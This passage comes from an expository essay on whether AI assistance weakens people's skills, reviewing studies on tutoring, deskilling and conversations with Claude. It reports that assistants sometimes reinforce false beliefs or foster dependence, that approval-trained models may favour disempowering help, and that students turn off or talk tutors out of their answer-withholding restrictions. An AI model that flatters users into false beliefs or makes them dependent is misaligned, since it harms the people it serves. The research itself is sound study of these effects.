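People also start to ignore an assistant that interrupts too often. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, give the example of a car that warns its driver about a collision every time they pull into their own garage. Steyvers and Mayer model a person who becomes more likely to follow advice after useful advice and less likely after unnecessary advice. In their main simulation, each piece of unnecessary advice cuts the probability of following advice by 30%. After five in a row, someone who started out following all advice follows about one piece in six.

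The simulated person made the right decision every time in familiar situations and 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. With constant advice they were right 85% of the time overall, and with no advice 77%. With an assistant that planned ahead and mostly withheld advice in familiar situations, they were right 91% of the time. When Steyvers and Mayer reduced the person's success in familiar situations to 80%, constant advice worked as well as any other approach.

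These simulations support making warnings more selective as Dana becomes more experienced. If the assistant stops reminding her about bills she never forgets, she is more likely to read its message about the shares. This reason doesn't depend on teaching her anything. But the simulations assume that the advice is never wrong, and nobody has checked their assumptions against real behaviour. The simulated person also never improves, so an assistant built only on this model would stay quiet to keep its influence and would not try to make Dana less dependent on it, even by the time she is fifty.

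### Applying the takeover rule to an assistant

The takeover model is a rough guide for an assistant because it simplifies how people learn. It holds the child's skill fixed during each task, so practice never makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. It also treats learning only as a bonus for success, although people learn from failed attempts too. A carer who followed the model's rule exactly would take over too early from someone who was improving with each try.

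Every failure in the model also costs the same small amount. That suits a strap on a shinguard, but not the account number for the deposit on a flat, where one wrong digit could lose the money. If Dana has only one attempt, and a failure causes a loss $L$, letting her try is better than taking over when

$$m\,r_{\text{success}} - (1-m)L \ge r_{\text{takeover}}$$

With the earlier rewards of 1 and 0.6, she needs a 64% chance of success if $L$ is 0.1, and a 93% chance if $L$ is 5. The same competence can therefore be enough for one task and far too little for another. The model includes only waiting and taking over, and leaves out the hints, questions and checks that make up most of good teaching. An assistant can do better than either by letting her type the number and checking it before the money leaves.

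Finally, an assistant usually sees much less than a parent does. The parents at the museum could watch their child's hands and face, and could tell whether the child was stuck or looking at the pictures. If Dana opens her budget and then stops typing, she might be confused, thinking, or on the phone. An assistant that started with Beta(2,2) and counted each silent minute as a failed attempt would finish the budget for her during a five-minute call. It could instead ask whether she wants help, which takes her a few seconds to answer and leaves her in charge of the budget. If she has asked the assistant to do the budget, it doesn't have to decide whether to take over, and if she tells it to leave the budget alone, the decision no longer depends on her chance of success.

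## Telling whether help is weakening a person

An assistant can choose sensible moments to step in and still leave a person less able to manage alone. Suppose Dana's assistant has handled her bills since she was nineteen, and 95% of them go out on time. That figure measures how well Dana and the assistant do together, and it would be just as high if she had forgotten how to pay a bill.

### Three scores

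To find out what help has done to people's own ability, an evaluator needs three scores. Let $A$ be how well people do with the help, $R$ how well they do once it is gone, and $N$ how well similar people do who never had it. Then

$$A - R = (A - N) + (N - R)$$

The left side, $A - R$, is the drop people notice when help disappears. It combines the benefit of the help, $A - N$, with the harm to their own ability, $N - R$. If $A$ is 95, $N$ is 75 and $R$ is 60, the drop is 35 points, but only 15 of them are harm. If $R$ were 75, people would still drop 20 points because they had lost a good assistant.

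A person's own earlier score is a poor substitute for $N$. Someone who goes from 50 to 60 while using an assistant has improved, but might have reached 75 without it. Researchers should also assign the help at random, because people often look for help when they are already struggling.

Many studies of AI measure only how people perform with its help. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Doctors at every skill level found more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they had an AI detection device. That is good news for patients, but it doesn't show how the same doctors would do if the device broke.

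People's scores with help can also poorly predict their scores without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI. Predictions based on how people did with the AI overestimated how they would do alone. People who asked for AI help also did worse afterwards, but because they chose to ask, the AI may not be the whole reason.

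### School mathematics with two kinds of tutor

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues) measured all three scores for nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took a closed-book exam on similar problems.

During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but came with the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The school had assigned students to these classes at random.

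| Group | Average mark in practice | Average mark in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48%, but in the exam its users scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks and made almost no difference to exam marks.

The size of the drop in marks once students no longer had the laptops was a misleading measure of harm. Marks fell by about 33 points with GPT Tutor, which did no detectable harm, but by only 15 points with GPT Base, which did detectable harm.

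GPT Base's wrong answers do not seem to explain the harm. It was right only about half the time when asked for an answer, and its errors of reasoning lowered practice marks a lot, but those errors had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. This makes sense if students were copying, because a copied right answer teaches no more than a copied wrong one. A newer model that made no mistakes would raise practice marks, but there is no obvious reason it would raise exam marks.

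The students with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought it had helped them do better in the exam. So asking Dana whether her assistant is making her dependent would be a weak test.

The exam came straight after practice, so it shows that students with GPT Base learned less that day, but not that they lost anything they already knew.

### Giving up sooner

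Even a few minutes of help can change how people behave after it ends. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* describes three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Some had an AI that would give them the answer to each problem. They then lost access to it without warning, and everyone had to work on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and wrong answers didn't affect their pay.

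| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm because it left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with AI could pass that test by copying. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker people stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems in the second experiment could be due to chance.

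Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so these people had probably missed some practice and become less willing to try. The paper suggests that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. Annoyance at losing the AI may also have contributed. All the tests came immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether the effect lasts for hours or months.

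How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the fraction problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. But people chose how to use it, and those who ignored it completely solved 89%. They had worked without help, just like the people who never had AI, so they probably scored higher because they were more able or more motivated from the start.

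Young children also seem to persist less on a new challenge after an adult has taken over an earlier one, as the psychologist Julia Leonard and colleagues reported in 2021. An AI that supplies answers may therefore be causing a problem that already existed in human care.

Help can also discourage people who don't receive it. In *Hidden costs of overparenting*, Wang, Shachnai and Leonard showed 32 children aged six to eight a very good drawing and told them a child their age had given it to the researchers. When asked how the drawing got to be so good, most credited the child's skill or effort, and hardly any mentioned a parent's help.

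In a second experiment, 50 children heard that they had solved 3 of 10 puzzles while others their age had solved 7, 8 or 9. Half also heard that the other children's parents had done many of the puzzles. The rest heard that the parents had only watched. These children rated their own ability lower, with a median of 3 out of 6, compared with 4 in the first group.

Wang and colleagues measured only what children thought of themselves. But if feeling less able makes people try less, then helping some people could also lower $N$, the score of people who never had help. A student who compares her own essay with classmates' AI-written ones might lose confidence without ever using a chatbot herself. Comparing people who had help with people who didn't would then underestimate the harm.

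### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 experienced programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. Using AI didn't save significant time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. It did help people finish, since four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

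From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
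| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the 86% could just mean that two good programmers like asking questions. Still, the AI wrote the code for some of the highest scorers as well as some of the lowest. An evaluator who measured only how much work the AI did would put both in the same category.

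The study also shows how hard it is to keep a comparison group from using AI. In an early trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. If a third of the comparison group has the same help, a true difference of 15 points will look like about 10. Shen and Tamkin solved this by changing the recruitment platform and watching recordings of people's screens.

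Outside experiments, the evidence about learners is less direct. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that recent groups of learners practise differently from earlier ones, in a way that is consistent with AI use. Its tests make some other explanations unlikely, but they don't establish that AI caused the change.

### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

Help can keep students and programmers from learning a new skill, but with experts the worry is that it will weaken a skill they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this in 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, who averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

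In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

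If the AI caused the fall, then in about one patient in seventeen, doctors were missing adenomas they would have caught before. But the study has no group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever having the AI, and those months were unusual. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could also have lowered the detection rate.

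The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, although such devices raised the rate by about 8 points on average in randomised trials. Either the doctors had lost so much skill in three months that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had lowered the rate with and without AI. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is small enough to be chance, but the second explanation looks at least as likely as the first.

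Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the problem is attention, and a doctor might recover after a few weeks of working alone, but nobody tested that. Another hospital put a similar device in half of its examination rooms for three years and found no sign that doctors got worse without it.

### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

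Some learners do better after AI help than after none. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Help from human tutors produced a smaller gain than ChatGPT's, but that difference could be due to chance.

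This is compatible with the harm that Bastani and colleagues found. Their comparison group had textbooks and notes, whereas the ChatGPT hints were compared with no help. An explanation can easily teach more than no help, even if an answer on demand can teach less than a textbook.

According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Karny and colleagues found in 2024 that help improved people's performance while they had it, but they detected no loss of skill or extra learning afterwards.

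A study can also be too small to detect a real loss. The 6-point gap in the improved fractions experiment was about a fifth of a standard deviation, and reliably detecting a gap of that size takes roughly 400 people in each group. An experiment the size of Shen and Tamkin's would usually fail to detect it.

Weak study designs can make AI look helpful as well as harmful. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* reports that pharmacy students' grades rose after their course introduced AI tutors. Like the Polish study, it compares one period with another, so any doubt this raises about the doctors' decline applies equally to the students' improvement.

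Results tend to be better when the AI makes people do the work. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that an AI mentor could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when its rules barred it from giving answers. GPT Tutor and the programmers' questions about concepts fit this pattern. The model's capability may matter less, since *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many earlier studies, found no reliable difference between versions of ChatGPT.

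*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is weakening or strengthening whole populations. The studies that can identify a cause are small and limited to particular settings, while the large datasets don't record what people can do alone. The paper also notes that tutoring software routinely estimates skill from each step a student takes, so companies could design their products to collect such data.

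To test whether its help is weakening one person, an assistant could help with some of her tasks for a while and then stop. Suppose it handles Dana's electricity and phone bills for six months while she handles her water and internet bills, and then she handles all four. If she then forgets the electricity and phone bills much more often than the other two, the help is probably part of the reason. The assistant should choose its two bills by coin flip, because otherwise Dana might give it the ones she already finds hardest. Four bills are too few to reveal a small effect, but repeating the test with thousands of users could reveal one.

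### Conversations that disempower people

*Who's in Charge?* is a much larger study than the experiments, though it doesn't measure skill. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

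Dana could run into all three kinds of risk. The assistant might agree with her unfounded suspicion that her flatmate is stealing. It might tell her that her boyfriend is a bad person before she has worked out what she thinks. Or it might write a breakup message that she sends unchanged. The classifier rated each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

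These figures are approximate. The classifier's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a "severe" case "moderate" would fall within that margin. Most of the conversations show only a potential for harm. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Those numbers are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

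The classifier also recorded dependence, from occasional discomfort without the AI to being unable to get through the day without it. Some people asked whether to shower or eat first. The classifier examined each conversation separately, so its results couldn't show whether the AI made people dependent or whether people who were already struggling turned to it.

### What users approve of

The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of risk. Ratings were also above average where people seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where people had acted against their values, often with signs of regret.

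So users give lower ratings when they notice harm. But someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory has no reason to complain about it, and the students who learned less with GPT Base didn't know they had. Ratings also come within minutes, too soon to reflect a loss of skill that may not show until the help is gone.

This matters because companies use people's ratings to train AI. They often train a preference model, a program that predicts which of several responses people would prefer, and then reward the AI for responses that score well. Suppose 80% of users approve when the assistant fixes Dana's budget, and 70% approve when it asks her to find the mistake herself. Training on approval favours fixing it every time, even if asking would leave her better off next month.

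The researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. This suggests that such training doesn't strongly push an AI towards disempowering people or protect them from it.

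High ratings may also reflect a real wish to hand over decisions, which people are entitled to do. A patient can reasonably leave the choice of antibiotic to a doctor. But Dana's approval looks the same whether she has sensibly delegated a chore or can no longer do it. To find out which has happened, a developer has to measure what Dana can do alone.

Carers also reward people for dependence. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Margret Baltes and colleagues recorded how nursing home staff responded to residents as they washed, dressed or ate. Staff usually responded at once with help and company when residents behaved dependently, and mostly ignored them when they managed alone. A resident who wanted company therefore had a reason to wait for help with dressing, even if she could dress herself.

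Accepting help got the residents company and could save their strength for things they cared about more, so Baltes didn't conclude that they were simply helpless. But a resident who stops dressing herself in order to have someone to talk to may eventually become unable to do it. An assistant that is warm and attentive when Dana asks for help, and silent when she finishes her budget alone, could reward her for needing help, as the nursing home staff reward the residents. User ratings also reward the AI for providing help, so an assistant could easily end up with both problems.

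### When losing a skill does no harm

Many people would say that a lost skill doesn't matter if the help is always there. Hardly anyone can still work out a square root by hand, but calculators make that harmless. *Who's in Charge?* makes a similar point about sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The paper counts a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

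This is right for many skills, but it depends on reliable access. A calculator costs a few dollars and works for years, whereas Dana's assistant needs a subscription, a connection and a company that stays in business. By the earlier estimate of her bills, three months of practice pays for itself if she later has to manage without the assistant for about four months. Over seven years, skipping the practice would therefore save her money only if the assistant were available more than 95% of the time. Where a single failure could be fatal, even 95% is far too low. Bastani and colleagues mention that the American aviation regulator advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

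The calculator comparison also assumes that nobody has to check the machine. Calculators are almost never wrong, but if an AI is wrong 5% of the time, someone has to catch its mistakes. If Dana loses her skill and goes from catching four in five of those mistakes to catching one in five, the share of decisions that go wrong rises from 1% to 4%. Having the assistant available all day doesn't help, because she needs that skill to catch its mistakes. Among the programmers, the largest gap between the two groups was on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to supervise an AI.

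As assistants improve, people will need to check them less. If the assistant is wrong only 0.5% of the time, Dana's skill cuts the rate of bad decisions from 0.4% to 0.1%, which hardly matters for a phone bill. For a decision that could lose her whole $20,000, that reduction is worth $60 on average. A second AI could do some of the checking, but it can't settle whether her bank's assistant is recommending the bank's own fund for her benefit or the bank's.

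Finally, help can't replace the value of some skills. Someone who plays the piano badly doesn't want software to play it for them. Other skills matter because people build on them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* argues that a child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do both. The comparison with calculators is weakest for persistence, because people need it for almost everything they do, including learning to manage when a tool fails. The evidence that AI reduces persistence covers only a few minutes, but if the effect lasts, having a tool that does the arithmetic won't make up for the lost persistence.

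Dana can therefore let the assistant categorize her spending for the rest of her life and lose very little. She should be more reluctant to lose her ability to spot suspicious requests for money, because a fraudster can phone her when the assistant isn't listening.

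## Withdrawing help in stages

Suppose Dana, at nineteen, wants to learn to budget on her own. She would probably get most of her budgets wrong if the assistant stopped helping straight away, but she would get no practice if it kept doing them for her. Teachers usually deal with this by fading, which means removing support step by step as a learner succeeds with less of it.

### A procedure for fading help

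A designer first has to divide the help into levels. Dana's monthly budget might have five.

| Level | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| 4 | Does the whole budget while explaining it, then clears it for Dana to redo |
| 3 | Works through the hardest steps, such as saving for yearly bills, and leaves her the rest |
| 2 | Gives a specific hint, such as that her car insurance is due this month |
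| 1 | Gives a general prompt, such as asking whether she has included everything |
| 0 | Stays silent |

The assistant should start with a level of help at which Dana will probably succeed, based on what it knows about her skill. It then gives less help when she succeeds and more when she fails. She can get more help at any level by asking.

Only what Dana does herself can count as a success. If the assistant counted budgets it had finished, it would reduce its help without having learned anything about her, so she redoes the budget at level 4. Asking for help shouldn't count as a failure, because she may just be in a hurry. The assistant can leave the level where it is and wait for her next attempt.

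The order of the levels also needs testing. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, questions whether showing always gives more help than telling, since a tutor can also dictate every step. If beginners do no better with the hint at level 2 than with the prompt at level 1, the designer effectively has four levels instead of five.

### How many successes to wait for

Suppose that at level $L$ Dana gets her budget right with probability

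$$p = 0.35 + 0.15L$$

so she succeeds 35% of the time alone and 95% of the time with the most help. One possible rule drops a level after a single success and rises a level after a single failure. It hovers where success and failure are equally likely, which is level 1.

Another rule reduces help only after three successes in a row, but still increases it after one failure. If the chance of success on each attempt is $p$, the chance of three in a row is $p^3$. The level of help therefore hovers where $p^3$ is about a half, which means $p$ is about 0.79. At level 3 she succeeds 80% of the time, and $0.8^3$ is 0.512, so her help stays near that level.

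If her skill stayed the same, she would spend her time like this in the long run:

| Level | Chance of success | Share of budgets, dropping after one success | Share of budgets, dropping after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 2% | 27% |
| 3 | 80% | 11% | 41% |
| 2 | 65% | 26% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 34% | 7% |
| 0 | 35% | 26% | 1% |

Overall, she would get about 55% of her budgets right under the first rule and 78% under the second.

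Practice should improve her skill, and help then decreases under both rules without anyone setting a date. Once she can do half her budgets alone, the first rule settles near level 0 and the second near level 2. When she can do 65% alone, the second rule settles near level 1, and at 80% both settle near level 0.

Waiting for three successes is slow, though. Dana budgets once a month, so she would need at least a year to get from level 4 to level 0, compared with four months under the first rule. She could practise on old bank statements between budgets.

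More generally, a rule that waits for $k$ successes in a row before reducing help keeps the person's success rate near $p = 2^{-1/k}$, which is 71% for two successes and 87% for five. To keep someone succeeding 99% of the time, the assistant would have to wait for 69 successes in a row. That rules out this method for a task like sending the deposit on a flat. For a budget, where a mistake might mean a late fee, waiting for two or three successes seems reasonable. No experiment has established the best number for an adult learning to manage money.

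### Where the procedure comes from

The psychologists David Wood and David Middleton published a 1975 study of mothers teaching their young children to build a wooden construction. Children did better when their mothers gave more help after a failure and less after a success, an approach later called contingent tutoring. VanLehn (2007) quotes Wood and Middleton's verdict on three tutors who mostly showed the child how to assemble everything: "This approach was disastrous." But the mothers chose how to teach, and a child who learns quickly makes it easier for a parent to step back, so the study can't show that stepping back caused the learning.

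In 1976, Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross called this kind of teaching "scaffolding", after the temporary structures builders use. Their paper describes one tutor working with children on a construction task. It is a good source of ideas about what tutors do, including keeping a child interested and managing frustration, but it didn't compare ways of teaching.

Wood and colleagues ran that comparison in 1978, with 32 children in four groups of eight. Hendrick reports effects of 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations in favour of contingent teaching. Even the smallest would put the average child in the contingent group above 99.9% of another group. Effects that large are rare in education. With only eight children in a group, a few unusually keen children could produce much of the difference.

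Nobody closely repeated the experiment for more than 40 years. Then Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four kinds of teaching: demonstration, spoken instructions only, a mix of the two, and teaching that followed the contingent rule. Children in all four groups did equally well on their own afterwards.

The tutors followed their instructions 68.9% of the time, almost the same as the 70% in 1978, so poor tutoring doesn't explain why the effect disappeared. Three of the groups also did about as well as their 1978 counterparts. The exception was the contingent group, whose eight children in 1978 attempted the task far more often than children did in the replication.

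This is strong evidence against the simple rule for three-year-olds in a short lesson, but weaker evidence about adults who choose to learn something over months. In *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit told Utrecht University that scaffolding doesn't work as well as people believed, which is different from not working at all, and that much depends on timing. Wood had developed similar doubts about when to intervene. Hendrick quotes him as writing, 25 years after the experiment, "I used to think this was a relatively straightforward issue, but not anymore".

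There is better evidence that beginners and experts need different amounts of help. Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that strong support can help people who know little about a subject but may hold back people who know more. Guidance helps beginners because they have too much to keep in mind at once, but it gives people who already know the steps more to read.

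In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues combined 60 studies of this effect, with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, people with little prior knowledge learned more with high support, by 0.505 standard deviations, and people with a lot of prior knowledge learned less with it, by 0.428. High support would move an average beginner from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, and an average expert down to about the 33rd. The effect was weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies covered primary schools.

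These results support giving Dana a lot of help at first and less later. They also suggest that leaving too much help in place can do harm beyond wasting her time. But the studies mostly compared fixed amounts of help, so they provide little evidence on whether an assistant should wait for one success or three before reducing help.

Education researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the open question of how much help to give and how much to withhold. Some experiments with tutoring software favour a middle amount of help, but "middle" is hard to define for a new task. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites one classroom study in which closely adjusted support improved students' achievement only when the teacher gave it infrequently.

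Engineers worked on the same problem for robots that help stroke patients move an arm or a leg. David Reinkensmeyer and colleagues designed controllers that adjust the robot's help after every movement:

$$a_{n+1} = f a_n + g e_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the amount of help on movement $n$, $e_n$ is the patient's error, and $f$ and $g$ are settings. Suppose a patient who makes no effort misses the target by 10 centimetres without help, and each unit of help removes one centimetre. If $f$ is 1, the help builds up to 10 units and stays there. The arm then reaches the target every time, so the patient has no reason to try. If $f$ is 0.8 and $g$ is 0.4, the help settles at about 6.7 units, and the arm stops 3.3 centimetres short unless the patient makes an effort.

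The robot therefore withdraws help by default and adds it back only after errors. In experiments, patients did relax and let the machine take over when its help never decreased. It is less clear whether withdrawing help improves recovery. In a British trial of 770 stroke patients, published in 2019, robot training did not improve use of the arm significantly more than usual care. But the trial compared robots with other treatment and had no group whose robot gave constant help.

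### Language-model tutors that adjust their help

Few tutors built on language models follow the whole procedure. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies. Of the tutors in these studies, 62 had an explicit teaching strategy. Only 20 kept an estimate of what the learner knew, and 14 of those used it to choose what to do next. Nine studies had tutors with all three features and also measured learner or task outcomes.

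One of the more encouraging results in their survey comes from a five-month high-school trial in which software adjusted the difficulty of practice problems but left the help unchanged. Students who used it did better on an unassisted final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence of problems.

Hou and colleagues tested fading more directly. They gave 131 adults three Python programming tasks, each with a different tutor running on the same language model. One tutor answered questions and wrote code whenever the learner asked, and a second only asked questions. The third increased its help in steps for each decision the program needed. It first named the decision and pointed to where the answer could be found, then gave a specific hint, then worked through a similar but smaller problem. If none of that helped, it made the decision for the learner. As soon as the learner used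 the help, it went back to the lightest level.

| | Answers on request | Only asks questions | Raises and fades help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, out of 5 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Frustration, out of 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked it to write code or a plan | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |
| Sessions in which it gave away the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |

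The fading tutor wrote more code than the tutor that answered on request, but it wrote each piece after the learner had dealt with the decision involved. Learners put in about as much effort with the fading tutor as with the one that only asked questions, and they were less frustrated. A designer can therefore build a tutor that asks a lot of learners and still does some of the work for them.

But the experiment didn't test what people could do afterwards, so it can't show that they learned more. It also left out 31 of the 162 people who started, most of whom had finished no tasks. If some of them quit out of frustration, the ratings wouldn't reflect that.

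The tutor's record also shows that success is hard to recognise in a conversation. The tutor reduced its help 515 times, but only 282 of those reductions followed an answer to its question. People often pasted in a corrected program or wrote that they were fine. When they had explained the decision in full, the tutor still made 30.3% of the unsettled decisions for them, compared with 20.4% after a bare "it's fine". The figure was 65% after a reply about some other decision, though there were only 20 such cases. Across all replies, the gap was smaller, with 28.8% for those that addressed the right decision and 40.3% for those that didn't.

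So if Dana is stuck on her insurance, a short reply about the insurance is probably a better sign than a long one about groceries. The assistant can also check the budget itself without interpreting her reply.

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, did test people afterwards. They recruited 400 adults who had failed to write an equation for a fence along a river, and gave them three similar practice problems. For example, a rectangular yard uses 500 feet of fencing and has a 10-foot gate that needs none, so the equation is $2x + 2y - 10 = 500$. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer, a second also got a standard explanation, and a third got both plus an explanation of their own mistake. A fourth group talked with a tutor that withheld the answer and asked easier and easier questions until they found it.

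People in the fourth group corrected 64% of their errors during these conversations. On test questions like the ones they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations. They also found the session less frustrating, although it took nearly twice as long. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the conversations wouldn't improve learning, which makes the result more convincing.

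Some of the gain may come from the extra time. The test also took place in the same online session, so it can't show what people remembered a week later. The tutor stepped in after an error and stopped once the person had succeeded, but it didn't reduce its help from one problem to the next. The experiment is good evidence for restoring help after a failure, but it has little bearing on how fast to withdraw it.

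A designer shouldn't rely on a language model to keep track of the current level of help. Adak and colleagues cite research in which tutors that had to match a learner's proficiency drifted away from it over long conversations. An ordinary program can store Dana's level for each kind of task, apply the rule, and set how much help the model should give each time.

### Study modes and how people evade them

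AI companies already offer settings that hold back answers. ChatGPT's Study Mode guides students with questions, and Guided Learning in Google's Gemini and the learning mode in Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way. When OpenAI launched Study Mode in July 2025, it worked by giving the model extra instructions, and students could switch it off in the middle of a conversation.

Many students switch such settings off when they can. Hou and colleagues cite a programming course where half of 885 students turned off an AI teaching assistant's restrictions. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) lists their main reasons as wanting help with solving problems, time pressure, poor self-regulation and curiosity. Some of these are reasonable, since a student with an hour until the deadline may want the answer that night and leave the explanation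 until the next day.

Locking the setting doesn't solve the problem, because students can open another chatbot. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a teacher describes building a tutor for a class of about fifteen. The tutor asked questions and withheld answers. The teacher found it excellent for students who wanted to learn but useless for those who just wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away".

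Students can also ignore the tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly chosen students used Khan Academy's maths exercises with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that the researchers had set to coach rather than give answers. Nearly everyone tried it, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions where they made mistakes. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The education news site Chalkbeat reported that some students tried to talk the tutor into giving answers.

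Students in the trial gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in mathematics. Other research found a gain of about 0.10 from a similar amount of Khan Academy practice without the AI, and 0.32 from human tutors. The trial didn't compare the exercises with and without Khanmigo, so it can't isolate the AI tutor's effect, but there is no sign that Khanmigo added much.

Asher and colleagues think tutors like Khanmigo fail partly because they wait for students to ask. Their own tutor appeared after every mistake, but they were paying adults to finish a 20-minute session. A thirteen-year-old who doesn't want to do fractions might close the tutor.

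Withholding help can also annoy people who want it. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and Narne (2026) randomly assigned 132 programming students to four versions of a teaching assistant. The students gave their lowest ratings to the version that asked guiding questions even though it could see the whole problem and their solution, and they said it did less to help them finish. Ratings help predict whether someone will come back, but they don't measure learning. The students in Bastani and colleagues' experiment didn't notice that they had learned less.

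### Withdrawing help too early, or from someone who didn't want to learn

A lucky run can make a beginner look ready. Under the rule that drops a level after each success, Dana's chance of going straight from level 4 to level 0 in four budgets is

$$0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.65 \times 0.50 \approx 0.25$$

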